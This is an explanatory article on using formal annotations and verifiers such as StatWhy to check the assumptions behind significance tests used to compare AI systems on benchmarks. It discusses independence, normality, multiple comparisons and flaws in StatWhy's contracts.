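# Machine-checkable statistical assumptions in AI evaluation reports

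## What a significance test assumes and what an annotation can say about it

Machine-checkable statistical assumptions are conditions that an analyst writes in a formal notation next to the code of a statistical test, so that a program can check whether the analysis respects them. A significance test has its stated error rate only under certain conditions. Computer scientists have had methods for proving that a program meets conditions attached to its text since the late 1960s, and since 2021 researchers have built several logics and tools that combine such methods with the assumptions of statistical tests.

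AI evaluation is one field that could use machine-checkable statistical assumptions. Developers and outside testers compare AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and readers take a higher score as evidence of a better system. Each question or task is called an item, and each attempt by a system at an item is called a run. How much a gap between two scores means depends on the number of items, how the items relate to one another, and how the analyst chose that comparison.

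### From two scores to a p-value

Suppose two language models, A and B, answer the same 500 reading-comprehension questions, five on each of 100 passages. An answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher than B's. This would happen if, for example, A alone answered 75 questions correctly, B alone answered 50 correctly, and the two scored the same on the other 375.

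A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that there is no real effect. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B have equal accuracy over all questions of this kind, of which the 500 are a sample. (The quantity a test is about is its estimand. Someone interested only in these 500 questions would have a different estimand and could ignore the chance involved in which questions were sampled.) The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. Before looking at the scores, the analyst picks a threshold called the significance level (α), usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive.

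Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, gives the standard definition of a valid p-value: when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below *t* is at most *t*, for every threshold *t*. For example, a valid p-value is at or below 0.05 at most one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true.

For A and B the calculation is short. Because both models answered the same questions, the analyst can subtract B's score from A's on each one, which makes this a paired comparison. The 500 differences are all 1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error, a measure of how far the mean typically strays from its true value in a sample of this size:

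    standard error = 0.5 / √500 ≈ 0.0224
    z = 0.05 / 0.0224 ≈ 2.24

Under a normal curve, the probability of a value at least 2.24 standard errors from zero, in either direction, is about 0.025. This p-value is below 0.05, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired formula for comparing language models because two models tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared variation. If A scored 70% and B 65%, an analyst who treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would get a standard error of 0.0296 and a p-value of about 0.09, and would not reject the null hypothesis.

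A test can also miss a real difference, which is a false negative. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. With a standard error of 0.0224, the power is about 61% if A's true lead is 5 points and about 27% if it is 3. Low power limits what a benchmark can show, but it does not raise the false-positive rate, so it does not count as a broken condition below. In 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* reported that some widely used benchmark datasets were already too small to measure further progress among the best models.

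### Three conditions behind the 0.025

The first condition is independence. Dividing by √500 treats the 500 differences as independent, but differences on five questions about the same passage may not be. If A happens to follow an argument that B misreads, A can gain three or four points from that one piece of luck. When differences within a passage are positively correlated, the naive standard error is too small, which makes the p-value too small and produces false positives more than 5% of the time.

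The effect can be large. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points for one model's score with the naive formula and 1.34 points with a formula that accounts for questions sharing a passage. If the standard error of a difference were too small by the same factor of three, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about half the time. The corrected error bar for A and B is also wider if answers within a passage are positively correlated.

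The step from 2.24 to 0.025 also assumes a large enough sample, because it uses the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the error in this approximation by simulating a model that answers independent right-or-wrong questions. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, but with 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained it 92.5% of the time. The matching test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the interval excludes it, so the test would wrongly reject the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

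The normal approximation is less accurate for smaller samples. A model that gets 20 out of 20 questions right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its confidence interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues list benchmarks small enough for the approximation to be unreliable, including a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and one of 75 machine-learning contests. Five hundred independent questions would be plenty. Not every significance test needs the approximation. McNemar's exact test treats the 125 questions on which A and B disagree as coin tosses and gives a p-value of about 0.03 without using a normal curve, though it still assumes independence.

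The remaining condition is that the analyst fixed the comparison in advance. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the analyst compares them on ten independent benchmarks and reports the one with the smallest p-value. The chance that at least one of the ten falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the ten tests are correlated, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and Abuah points out that it can't be determined from the p-values alone.

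The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests in the family, meaning all the tests whose false positives the analyst wants to control together. It works however the tests are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. It is also strict. If the comparison of A and B was one of only three, the threshold drops to about 0.017, and the p-value of 0.025 is no longer significant.

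The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, which sometimes can't be counted. An analyst may run a single test but choose it after seeing which scores look promising. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths, and an honest analyst can do it without noticing. The single test still has a multiple-comparisons problem because of all the other tests the analyst would have run if the data had looked different.

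### What researchers do in practice

NLP papers often neglected significance testing even before the present generation of language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the 180 experimental long papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Only 63 checked significance. Of those, 42 named the test they used, and 6 of the 42 chose a wrong one. In a separate but overlapping count, 110 of the conference's papers used several datasets and so needed a correction for multiple tests. Only three made one, and all three used the Bonferroni correction.

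Even 36 is generous, because Dror and colleagues did not mark a paper down for treating dependent sentences as independent. They counted a test as wrong only if it did not suit the type of score or the size of the test set. They listed dependence as an open problem and wrote that the independence assumption is "rarely true" in language processing, where many test sentences come from the same article or the same parliamentary debate.

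*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) annotated 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. The share that tested significance peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors judged a difference by its size instead. To show why that is unsafe, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated ten thousand times. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Many papers would present a gap that large as decisive, but it was not statistically significant.

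Recent figures are no better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The A and B calculation treats the 500 questions as random draws from a larger population, but random sampling played some part in only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed and was the sole method in 7.0%. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

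Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited preprints from 2024 to 2026 and found 227 that compared systems by the scores of an LLM judge, a language model that marks the answers of other models. In the main coding, 45.8% of these reported uncertainty of any kind (the abstract gives a range of 46–67%), and 19.8% stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. The two reviews count different sorts of paper, so the rise from 16% to 46% is not a trend. Medical imaging looks similar, with over half the papers that *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) surveyed from the 2023 MICCAI conference giving no measure of uncertainty.

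When a judge scores the outputs, a significance test also assumes that the judge's errors do not favour one system. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. This problem does not affect A and B, because they are marked against an answer key. Arawjo also notes that almost none of the tools people use for small evaluations quantify uncertainty, so an analyst who relies on them has no p-value whose assumptions need checking.

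All these percentages measure whether a paper includes a test or an error bar, and a paper can include both without explaining why its observations count as independent. Other sciences expect authors to address such assumptions. In animal research, the ARRIVE reporting guideline, reproduced on the EQUATOR Network's *7b. Statistical Assumptions* page, says authors should describe how they assessed whether the data met the test's assumptions and what they did if the data did not. If they tested none of the assumptions, they should say so explicitly. The equivalent in AI research is less demanding. The author checklist at the end of *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the line "The assumptions made should be given", with normally distributed errors as the example, but that line does not require authors to say how they assessed the assumptions.

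### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

ARRIVE asks for a sentence of prose, so a human reviewer has to notice when it is missing or wrong. An annotation puts the same content in a form a program can process.

Programmers have long used annotations for simpler matters. Consider a line of code that divides a total by a count *n*. Division by zero has no result, so the line has a precondition, a condition that must hold before it runs: *n* is not zero. It also has a postcondition, which holds once it has run: the result times *n* equals the total. Together with the code they form a Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who introduced this style of reasoning in 1969:

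    {n ≠ 0}   result := total / n   {result × n = total}

The triple means that if the precondition holds and the code finishes, the postcondition holds. It does not cover the case where *n* is zero.

Suppose a larger program contains this line inside a branch that begins "if *n* > 0". A tool for deductive verification reads the program without running it and generates a verification condition, a logical formula whose proof would show that the code meets its annotations. Here the formula is "for every whole number *n*, if *n* > 0 then *n* ≠ 0", which an automatic prover proves immediately. Without the "if", the formula becomes "every whole number is different from zero", which is false, and the tool flags the line. The programmer can either restore the check or give the larger program the precondition *n* ≠ 0, which makes callers responsible for ensuring it.

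A significance test fits the same mould:

    {the 500 differences are independent;
     500 is enough for the normal approximation;
     the analyst fixed this comparison before seeing scores}
    run the paired test on A and B
    {the p-value is valid for "A and B are equally accurate"}

The postcondition states only that if A and its comparator are equal, an analyst who rejects at 0.05 has at most a 5% risk of a false positive. It does not state that A is better.

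"The differences are independent" is a different kind of precondition from "*n* is not zero". If there is no proof that *n* is nonzero, one more line of code can check it conclusively. Independence is a property of the process that produced the numbers. The same list of ones, zeros and minus ones could have come from 500 unrelated questions or from 100 passages with five questions each, and no calculation on the list alone can establish for certain which. A column of passage names helps because the analyst can then look for correlation within passages, but finding none in the sample is only evidence that the process has none.

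*StatWhy* (2024) describes a verifier for hypothesis-testing programs. Its annotations remind analysts to check a test's requirements "empirically and approximately", using what they know of the data. The verifier itself checks for requirements that the analyst has left out or stated incorrectly.

### Proved, tested and declared conditions

A reader of an annotated result therefore needs to know how each condition was settled, and there are three ways. A proved condition follows from the code alone. A tested condition is one that someone, or some program, has examined on the data or the logs. A declared condition rests on the analyst's word. The conditions of the A and B comparison spread over all three, and some that sound like one condition come apart into several:

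| Condition | What could settle it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The code applies the paired formula to differences | Analysis of the code | Proved |
| The Bonferroni divisor equals the number of tests in the program | A count of the tests in the code | Proved |
| The data hold 500 differences, one per question | A count of the rows | Tested |
| Differences within a passage are uncorrelated | An estimate from the scores and passage names | Tested, with room for error |
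| The passages are independent of one another | Knowledge of how the benchmark's makers collected them | Declared |
| Nobody tried other comparisons first | The analyst's word, or complete logs | Declared, or tested if the logs exist |

The rows marked "tested" differ considerably in strength. Counting rows gives a definite answer, but estimating a correlation is subject to statistical error. The guidance on the EQUATOR Network page illustrates the problem with normality tests, which often miss departures from normality in small samples and detect departures too slight to matter in large ones. A report that marks a condition as tested should therefore also name the check and state how much data it used.

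A proof about an analysis file covers only the code in that file. A program can prove that the file contains four tests and that the analyst divided α by four. If the analyst ran a fifth test in a file that has since been deleted, the proof still holds, but the family of tests is missing one. The analyst therefore has to declare that the code includes every test they ran.

Declarations are still useful because a program can compare them with the rest of the analysis. If the analyst declares that the questions fall into passages and that answers within a passage may depend on one another, a test that needs 500 independent questions contradicts the declaration. A checker can find that contradiction before anyone loads the data, but only if the analyst has declared the passages. Abuah, whose language works on this principle, describes the checker's job as holding the analyst to the declarations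 "consistently".

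## Checking the conditions of a single t-test with StatWhy

The t-test is the usual test for a difference in means. It follows the same steps as the calculation for A and B, except that the analyst compares the result with Student's t-distribution instead of the normal curve. Student's distribution has heavier tails in small samples, which accounts for the error in estimating the standard deviation. The p-value is exact at any sample size if the observations are independent draws from a normal distribution. That condition describes the population, which nobody observes in full, so an analyst can't prove it from the code or the data.

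StatWhy checks only that the analyst has stated the conditions of the t-test. Yusuke Kawamoto, Kentaro Kobayashi and Kohei Suenaga built the tool on a logic that Kawamoto and Suenaga had developed earlier with Tetsuya Sato.

### A logic of statistical belief

Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, in *Formalizing Statistical Beliefs in Hypothesis Testing Using Program Logic* (2021), introduced belief Hoare logic, a version of Hoare's system whose conditions can mention what an analyst knows and believes. Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, gave it the form that StatWhy uses. A typical precondition for a t-test has three parts, joined by "and":

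    y ⇝ N(μ, σ²)   ∧   P φ   ∧   κ∅

The first part means that the dataset *y* is a sample from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are unknown. In this logic, a sample consists of independent draws from one distribution, so the formula covers independence as well as normality. In the second part, φ is the alternative hypothesis, which is the claim that the test may support, such as "the mean is not zero". P φ means that the analyst considers φ possible before running the test. If the analyst already knew φ to be false, a small p-value could only come from chance or a violated assumption, and the test would be pointless. The last part, κ∅, means that the analyst has run no earlier test.

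The postcondition is a statistical belief. It reads "by test *A* on data *y*, the analyst believes φ with a p-value of at most 0.05", and the logic defines it in terms of knowledge. An analyst knows a claim if it is true in every possible world that matches everything the analyst has observed. These worlds can differ in what the analyst can't observe, such as the true mean. To believe φ at the 0.05 level is to know that at least one of the following is the case:

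1. φ is true.
2. The sample is unluckily far from the population, to a degree that has a probability of at most 0.05 under the null hypothesis.
3. The data did not come from a population that meets the test's requirements.

For A and B, the belief at 0.025 means that the two models differ in accuracy, or the sample of questions was a one-in-forty accident, or the differences did not meet the conditions of the test. Belief is weaker than knowledge because the analyst doesn't know which of the three is the case, and φ may be false in the second and third. Knowing φ implies believing it, but believing φ does not imply that φ is true unless the p-value is zero.

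The 2021 version had only the first two alternatives. Adding the third made the definition more accurate, but it also made the belief easy to derive. Kawamoto and colleagues remark that the derivation of their rule for a two-tailed test uses only the fact that the analyst ran the test, not the premises about the population and the prior beliefs. An analyst who knows that the population is not normal automatically satisfies the belief formula through the third alternative. Kawamoto and colleagues keep the premises in the rule because the result is meaningless without them.

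Belief Hoare logic is sound, meaning that every Hoare triple it can prove is true. It is only relatively complete, meaning that every true triple has a proof if the implications between conditions used in some proof steps are taken as given. The logic needs this assumption because the conditions can contain arithmetic, and no workable set of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic. No algorithm can decide for every triple whether it is true. However, the conditions of many popular tests need neither arithmetic nor quantifiers such as "for every", and an algorithm can decide formulas of that simpler kind.

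Kawamoto and colleagues say that a conclusion from a test depends on three things: the test is a valid method, the population meets its conditions, and the program uses the test properly. A proof in the logic establishes the third. The logic takes the validity of the tests from statistics textbooks and leaves the analyst to confirm the conditions on the population by hand, so neither theorem shows whether a population is normal.

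### Annotating and verifying a one-sample t-test

At first people could use the logic only with pen and paper. StatWhy automates it for programs in OCaml, a functional programming language. Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, in *User Documentation for StatWhy v1.4.0*, begin with a function that takes a dataset *d* and runs a two-tailed t-test of whether the population mean differs from 1. The program first defines `t_n` as a normal distribution with an unnamed mean and variance. The annotation sits in a comment below the function, with the precondition under the keyword `requires` and the postcondition under `ensures`:

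| Part of the annotation | What the analyst states by writing it |
|---|---|
| `is_empty (!st)` | The store of earlier tests, `st`, is empty |
| `sampled d t_n` | The data are a sample from the normal distribution `t_n` |
| `d.scale = Interval` | Differences between values are meaningful, as with temperatures but not with ranks |
| `Possible fmlA_l` | The mean may be below 1 |
| `Possible fmlA_u` | The mean may be above 1 |
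| `Eq p = compose_pvs fmlA !st` (under `ensures`) | The returned number *p* is the p-value that follows from the store of tests |
| `StatB (Eq p) fmlA` (under `ensures`) | The analyst now believes, with p-value *p*, that the mean is not 1 |

The t-test command that the function calls has its own annotation, called a contract, which comes with StatWhy. Every caller must meet the contract's precondition, which consists of normality, a suitable scale and the two prior beliefs. The caller can then rely on the postcondition that the name of the test, the hypothesis and the p-value have been added to the store.

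To verify the program, StatWhy first uses an extended version of Cameleer, an existing translator, to turn the OCaml code and its annotations into WhyML. WhyML is the language of Why3, a general platform for deductive verification. Why3 then generates the verification conditions. For the call to the t-test, the formula has roughly this shape:

    given:     the store is empty
               d is a sample from t_n, and t_n is normal
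               d has an interval scale
               "mean < 1" is possible, "mean > 1" is possible
    to prove:  d is a sample from a normal distribution
               d has at least an interval scale
               "mean < 1" is possible, "mean > 1" is possible

Another condition requires the analyst's postcondition, written in the `ensures` clause, to follow from what the t-test's contract guarantees. Why3 passes these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas of logic and arithmetic can be true. The solvers here are cvc5 and Z3. StatWhy supplies lemmas about combining and comparing p-values, so the solver never has to compute a probability.

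Nearly every line to be proved is a copy of a given line, so the proof is easy and the check amounts to comparing two lists. If the analyst deletes `sampled d t_n`, nothing in the upper list connects the data to a normal distribution, and the solver can't prove the first line of the lower list.

The documentation includes this case. The example file contains the function twice, the second time without the `sampled` line. Why3 opens a window that shows the verification conditions beside the code. After the analyst runs StatWhy's proof strategy, a check mark appears beside the complete version. Clicking on the incomplete version, which fails, displays the formula that the solver could not prove, which means that `d` is a sample from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The window gives no advice in plain English, so the analyst has to recognise the formula as the normality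 condition and decide what to do about it.

StatWhy splits a long condition into separate goals so that the analyst can see which one failed. Kawamoto and colleagues also provide a second strategy that unfolds every definition at once. It is usually faster, but it can rewrite the goals so thoroughly that the analyst can't tell which precondition is missing, so they recommend the first strategy for finding errors. With either strategy, a failure means only that the solver found no proof, perhaps because it ran out of time, and the condition may still be true.

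On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max processor, StatWhy verified each t-test in under half a second: 0.46 seconds for the one-sample test, 0.44 for the paired test, 0.48 for Student's two-sample test and 0.43 for Welch's. Some tests with longer preconditions were slower. One-way analysis of variance took 2.55 seconds, the χ² test 5.50 and the Alexander-Govern test, which compares the means of several groups, 8.75. These times exclude writing the annotations, which probably takes the analyst longer.

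### How the contracts separate the variants

The t-test has several variants, and analysts commonly run the wrong one. StatWhy gives each variant its own contract, so the analyst's declarations determine which variants can pass verification.

The contract for the paired test includes `paired y1 y2`, which means that each value in one dataset has a partner in the other. The two-sample tests require `independent y1 y2` instead. Models A and B answered the same questions, so their scores are paired. If the analyst declares this, a call to a two-sample test fails verification. This check would have caught the mistake that raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.09 in the earlier example.

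The paired contract also requires each of the two populations to be normal, but a paired t-test uses only the differences, so only the differences need to be normal. Two normal populations can have differences that are not normal. For example, if a coin toss decides whether B's value equals A's or is its negative, both populations can be normal while half the differences are exactly zero. An analyst can avoid this problem by subtracting the scores first and running the one-sample test on the differences against a mean of zero. The arithmetic is identical, and the annotation then correctly requires the differences to be normal.

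Student's two-sample t-test assumes that the populations have equal variances, and its contract contains the predicate `eq_variance`. Welch's test works whether or not the variances are equal, and the documentation recommends it when equality can't be assumed. But the contract for Welch's test requires the variances to be unequal, so an analyst who believes they are equal and prefers the more cautious test would fail the check for no statistical reason.

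One-tailed and two-tailed tests require different prior beliefs. A two-tailed test checks for a difference in either direction, and its contract requires the analyst to consider both directions possible. An upper-tailed test checks only for a positive difference, and its p-value is half that of the two-tailed test when the observed difference is positive. Its contract requires the analyst to declare a negative difference impossible. For A and B, an upper-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.0125, but the analyst would first have to declare that B can't be the better model, which few evaluators could honestly do.

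This requirement is stricter than necessary to control the false-positive rate. If an analyst chooses an upper-tailed test in advance, it wrongly reports a positive difference at most 5% of the time, even if the true difference is negative. The danger is that an analyst picks the direction after seeing which model scored higher, which doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. StatWhy makes such an analyst write a claim that a reader can challenge, but it can't detect whether the claim was written before or after the analyst looked at the scores.

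The scale condition can also catch a mistake in AI evaluation. Suppose a language model rates answers from 1 to 5. If the analyst declares these ratings ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, a t-test on them fails verification. StatWhy also supports the Mann-Whitney and Wilcoxon tests, which work with ranks.

### What a successful verification proves

When StatWhy succeeds, it has shown that the analyst's preconditions cover those of every test the program calls, and that the stated conclusion follows from the tests' postconditions. This result depends on Why3 being sound and on each test's code being correct. StatWhy doesn't check that code, so verification would still succeed if a bug in the statistics library made the t-test divide by the wrong number.

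A false declaration passes as easily as a true one. An analyst can write `sampled d t_n` about incomes, waiting times or any other skewed data, and the solver will accept it in half a second because the line is there. The values in *d* are never checked, so StatWhy proves only that the declarations are complete. A precondition that contradicts itself is worse. If an analyst states both that two variances are equal and that they are not, no data can satisfy the precondition, but a prover can derive every verification condition because anything follows from a contradiction.

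*StatWhy* answers the objection about false declarations by saying that no tool could prove that a population is normal. Analysts therefore "are responsible for judging" whether it appears roughly normal, and the annotation reminds them to do so. Kawamoto and colleagues had likewise said of the logic that no general method exists for justifying such conditions rigorously, but that writing them out helps prevent errors in the choice of test.

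The reply is a good one for analysts who forget an assumption or don't know it. An analyst who didn't know that the t-test assumes normality will find out from the failed goal, and a reviewer gets a list of assumptions to question. The reply is weaker when the analyst already knows which annotations the tool requires, because the quickest way to clear a failed goal is to paste in the missing line, and after the first program the analyst can copy the whole block from the last file. *StatWhy* does not test whether people who write these annotations then examine their data. Its evaluation consists of worked examples and running times.

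### Testing the assumptions first

An analyst advised to check normality or variances may do so with another significance test. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, describe a widely accepted two-stage procedure in which the analyst runs a Shapiro-Wilk test of normality, then uses the t-test if that test does not reject normality and a nonparametric test, which does not assume a normal distribution, if it does. In *Orthogonal Drug Pooling Enhances Phenotype-Based Discovery of Ocular Antiangiogenic Drugs*, a study in zebrafish larvae, the researchers first tested for both normality and equal variances, then used the results to choose among Student's test, Welch's test and the Mann-Whitney test. Some software does part of this automatically. According to Wolfram's documentation for its t-test function, when there are two samples, the degrees of freedom, which set the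 shape of the t-distribution, depend on the result of a test for equal variances.

Using the same data for the preliminary test and the main test is a problem. Suppose one group has 10 observations with a variance of 4, the other has 40 with a variance of 1, and both populations are normal with the same mean. Student's test pools the variances, giving most of the weight to the larger, less variable group. The standard error is then about a third too small, and a nominal 5% test rejects the true null hypothesis about 18% of the time.

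A preliminary test for equal variances at the 5% level detects the difference in roughly four samples out of five. In the remaining samples, the small group looks less variable than it is. This makes the pooled standard error even smaller, and Student's test wrongly rejects in nearly a quarter of them. If the analyst uses Welch's test when the preliminary test finds a difference and Student's test otherwise, the overall false-positive rate is about 7%. This is much lower than the rate from always using Student's test, but Welch's test alone would keep it close to 5% without a preliminary test.

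The statistician Christian Hennig calls this the goodness-of-fit paradox. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), he explains that data that have passed a check of a model usually no longer follow that model, because the check has filtered them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo had argued that this does no harm as long as the check is independent of the main question. Hennig accepts this but notes that the vast majority of checks are not exactly independent, so someone has to work out the effect case by case. In the example above, the preliminary test and Student's test both use the sample variances, so they are not independent.

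*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) reports that studies of these combined procedures have mixed results, which depend on the particular pair of tests, and that surprisingly many researchers advise against preliminary testing. It quotes Fay and Proschan, who say that researchers should not use a normality test to choose between the t-test and the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test.

StatWhy's contracts for Student's and Welch's t-tests both include `Not (check_variance d)` for each population, which means that the analyst has not checked its variance. Kawamoto and colleagues describe this as the variance being "unknown to the programmer" and do not discuss preliminary tests. They may have been thinking of the Z-test, the natural choice when the variance is known. Read literally, though, the condition forbids the chain of tests in the zebrafish study. The contracts have no matching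 condition for normality, so nothing in them specifically excludes choosing a t-test because a Shapiro-Wilk test found no evidence against normality.

The statistical language in *Tea* (2019) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its users describe the study design, the hypothesis and any assumptions they are willing to make about the distributions, instead of naming a test. Tea turns this description into a constraint satisfaction problem in which each test is allowed only if its requirements hold. It then solves the problem to find the valid tests and runs them. If the assumptions of the t-test are not met, Tea switches to a nonparametric test. Tea generally chose the same tests as experts on analyses from popular tutorials, and in simulations of mistakes by non-experts it avoided errors that the wrong test could have caused.

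Tea examines the data as well as the description, so it catches a false declaration that StatWhy would accept. It also saves the user from having to know each test's requirements. However, the choice of test then depends on the data that the test will analyse, which may affect the error rate in the way Hennig describes. StatWhy leaves the choice to the analyst and verifies the program before there are any data. This order is an advantage in AI evaluation because an evaluator could publish the verified program before running the models, which would at least show that the scores did not influence the choice of test in that program.

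### Right-or-wrong scores

The scores of A and B are all 0 or 1, so they can't come from normal distributions. Their differences can't either, because they are all 1, 0 or −1. An analyst who takes the contract literally can't write `is_normal` about either population, so StatWhy will not verify a t-test on the scores. The same would be true for most AI benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong.

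Yet the t-test works well for 500 independent questions. With 500 differences, Student's distribution is almost identical to the normal curve, and the test gives the same p-value of about 0.025 as before. The central limit theorem justifies this result because the sample is large, even though the population is not normal. The t-test contracts have no condition on sample size, so an analyst can pass by falsely declaring normality for a benchmark of 15 questions and fail by truthfully declaring 500 right-or-wrong scores.

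A better contract might accept either a normal population or a sample large enough for the approximation. But "large enough" is hard to specify because it depends on the accuracy of the models, how the questions relate to one another and how much error the analyst will tolerate. An earlier version of *StatWhy* says that verifying the code inside a test would often be hard because some requirements, such as those on sample size, come from experience and may have no mathematical proof.

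The other option is a test that doesn't require normality. McNemar's exact test suits paired right-or-wrong scores, but it isn't among the more than thirty tests listed as supported in StatWhy 1.4. The binomial test is listed, and it does the same calculation if the analyst first discards the 375 questions on which A and B scored the same, then compares A's 75 wins with B's 50. StatWhy verified its example of a binomial test in 0.46 seconds. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is also listed, and it makes the same comparison when the differences are all 1, 0 or −1.

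Using the binomial test moves part of the analysis outside the annotation. The annotated test takes 125 coin tosses as input, and its contract does not cover the earlier step of pairing the answers and dropping the ties. A mistake in that step, such as matching A's answers to the wrong questions, would go unnoticed.

Changing the test also doesn't account for the shared passages. In belief Hoare logic, sampling means independent draws, so an analyst who writes `sampled` declares independence along with the distribution, perhaps without noticing. The predicate `independent y1 y2` doesn't help, because it concerns two datasets, not the observations within one. None of the t-test contracts lets the analyst state that each group of five questions shares a passage, so StatWhy would verify a one-sample test on the differences whether the 500 questions came from 500 passages or from 100.

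## Keeping a record of every test in StatWhy and Why3-py

Evaluators usually compare several AI systems, often on several benchmarks, and every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. To account for this, StatWhy records each test in a program and uses the record to work out which p-value the analyst may report.

### How the record produces a p-value

The record is the store `st`, which the t-test annotation required to be empty at the start. It is mutable, meaning that its contents change as the program runs, and the contract of each test command describes the change. For the paired t-test, the postcondition ends with this line:

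    !st = Cons ("ttest_paired", h, Eq pv) !(old st)

`Cons` adds an entry to the front of a list, so the new record is the old one plus an entry containing the name of the test, its alternative hypothesis *h* and its p-value *pv*. Tukey's test compares every pair in a set of groups and adds one entry per pair, so comparing seven groups adds 21 entries.

The function `compose_pvs` takes a hypothesis and the record and returns the tests' combined p-value for that hypothesis. If the record holds only one test, the result is that test's p-value. The analyst's postcondition states that the reported number equals this result, and the solver has to prove it. Verification happens before any data exist, so the proof must hold for any p-values.

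In the logic behind StatWhy, Kawamoto and colleagues define the history of tests as a multiset, a collection that counts repeats, so running the same test twice on the same data leaves two entries. A program can't tamper with the record because it can't refer to the variables that store these counts. It can change a count only by running another test.

### Two tests and one reported p-value

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one. StatWhy's documentation, by Kawamoto and colleagues, includes a short program that does this:

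    p1 := t-test of "the mean is not 1" on dataset d1
    p2 := t-test of "the mean is not 1" on dataset d2
    p  := the smaller of p1 and p2

The annotation below the program contains two claims: first, that *p* is the p-value for "the mean is not 1", and second, that this p-value is at most p1 + p2. When the program finishes, the record holds two tests of the same hypothesis, and `compose_pvs` returns "at most p1 + p2". The solver proves the second claim but cannot prove the first.

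Suppose the two datasets hold the differences between models A and B on two separate sets of questions, and each test is for whether the mean difference is nonzero. The first test gives a p-value of 0.04 and the second 0.30. The program returns 0.04, which looks significant, but the record of both tests only justifies reporting a p-value of at most 0.34, the sum of the two. If A and B are equally good and the two sets are independent, the smaller p-value falls below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases, almost twice the stated 5%.

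Kawamoto and colleagues also work through a program of this kind on paper. A belief based on one test requires the history to contain only that test. After two tests the history contains both, so neither p-value can support a belief by itself, and the analyst has to draw a conclusion from both tests together. The check does not depend on the analyst's motives, so it also detects the error when an analyst forgets to correct for the second test.

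The sum is safe but very strict. The documentation calls it the Bonferroni correction, and it rests on the same inequality, but the usual correction for two tests doubles the smaller p-value, which is equivalent to comparing it with 0.025. Doubling 0.04 gives 0.08, much less than the sum of 0.34. When A and B are equal and the tests are independent, the doubled value falls below 0.05 about 4.9% of the time and the sum only about 0.1% of the time. An analyst who adds p-values will therefore miss many real differences. StatWhy would apparently reject the doubled value too, because the postcondition requires the exact result of `compose_pvs`.

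### "Either" and "both"

Many conclusions in AI evaluation combine several comparisons. A developer might say that A beats at least one of its rivals B and C, or that it beats both. StatWhy lets the analyst join hypotheses with "or" and "and". Its `compose_pvs` function adds the p-values for "or" and takes the smallest for "and". The documentation has a verified example of each, with three t-tests on three groups. Verification takes about nine seconds for any number of hypotheses from two to ten.

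The rule for "and" is wrong under the usual definition of a p-value. The null hypothesis for "A beats B and A beats C" is "A does not beat B, or A does not beat C", because a single failure makes the claim false. The standard method is the intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. According to *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), the analyst may reject this null hypothesis only if every test is significant, meaning that the largest p-value is at or below α.

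Suppose the comparison with B gives 0.001 and the comparison with C gives 0.60. There is strong evidence that A beats B and almost none that it beats C:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Standard p-value | StatWhy's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B or C, or both | A beats neither | 0.002 (Bonferroni) | at most 0.601 |
| A beats both B and C | A fails to beat at least one | 0.60 (the larger) | at most 0.001 |

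StatWhy gives a much smaller p-value to the claim that A beats both than to the claim that A beats at least one, although the first claim implies the second.

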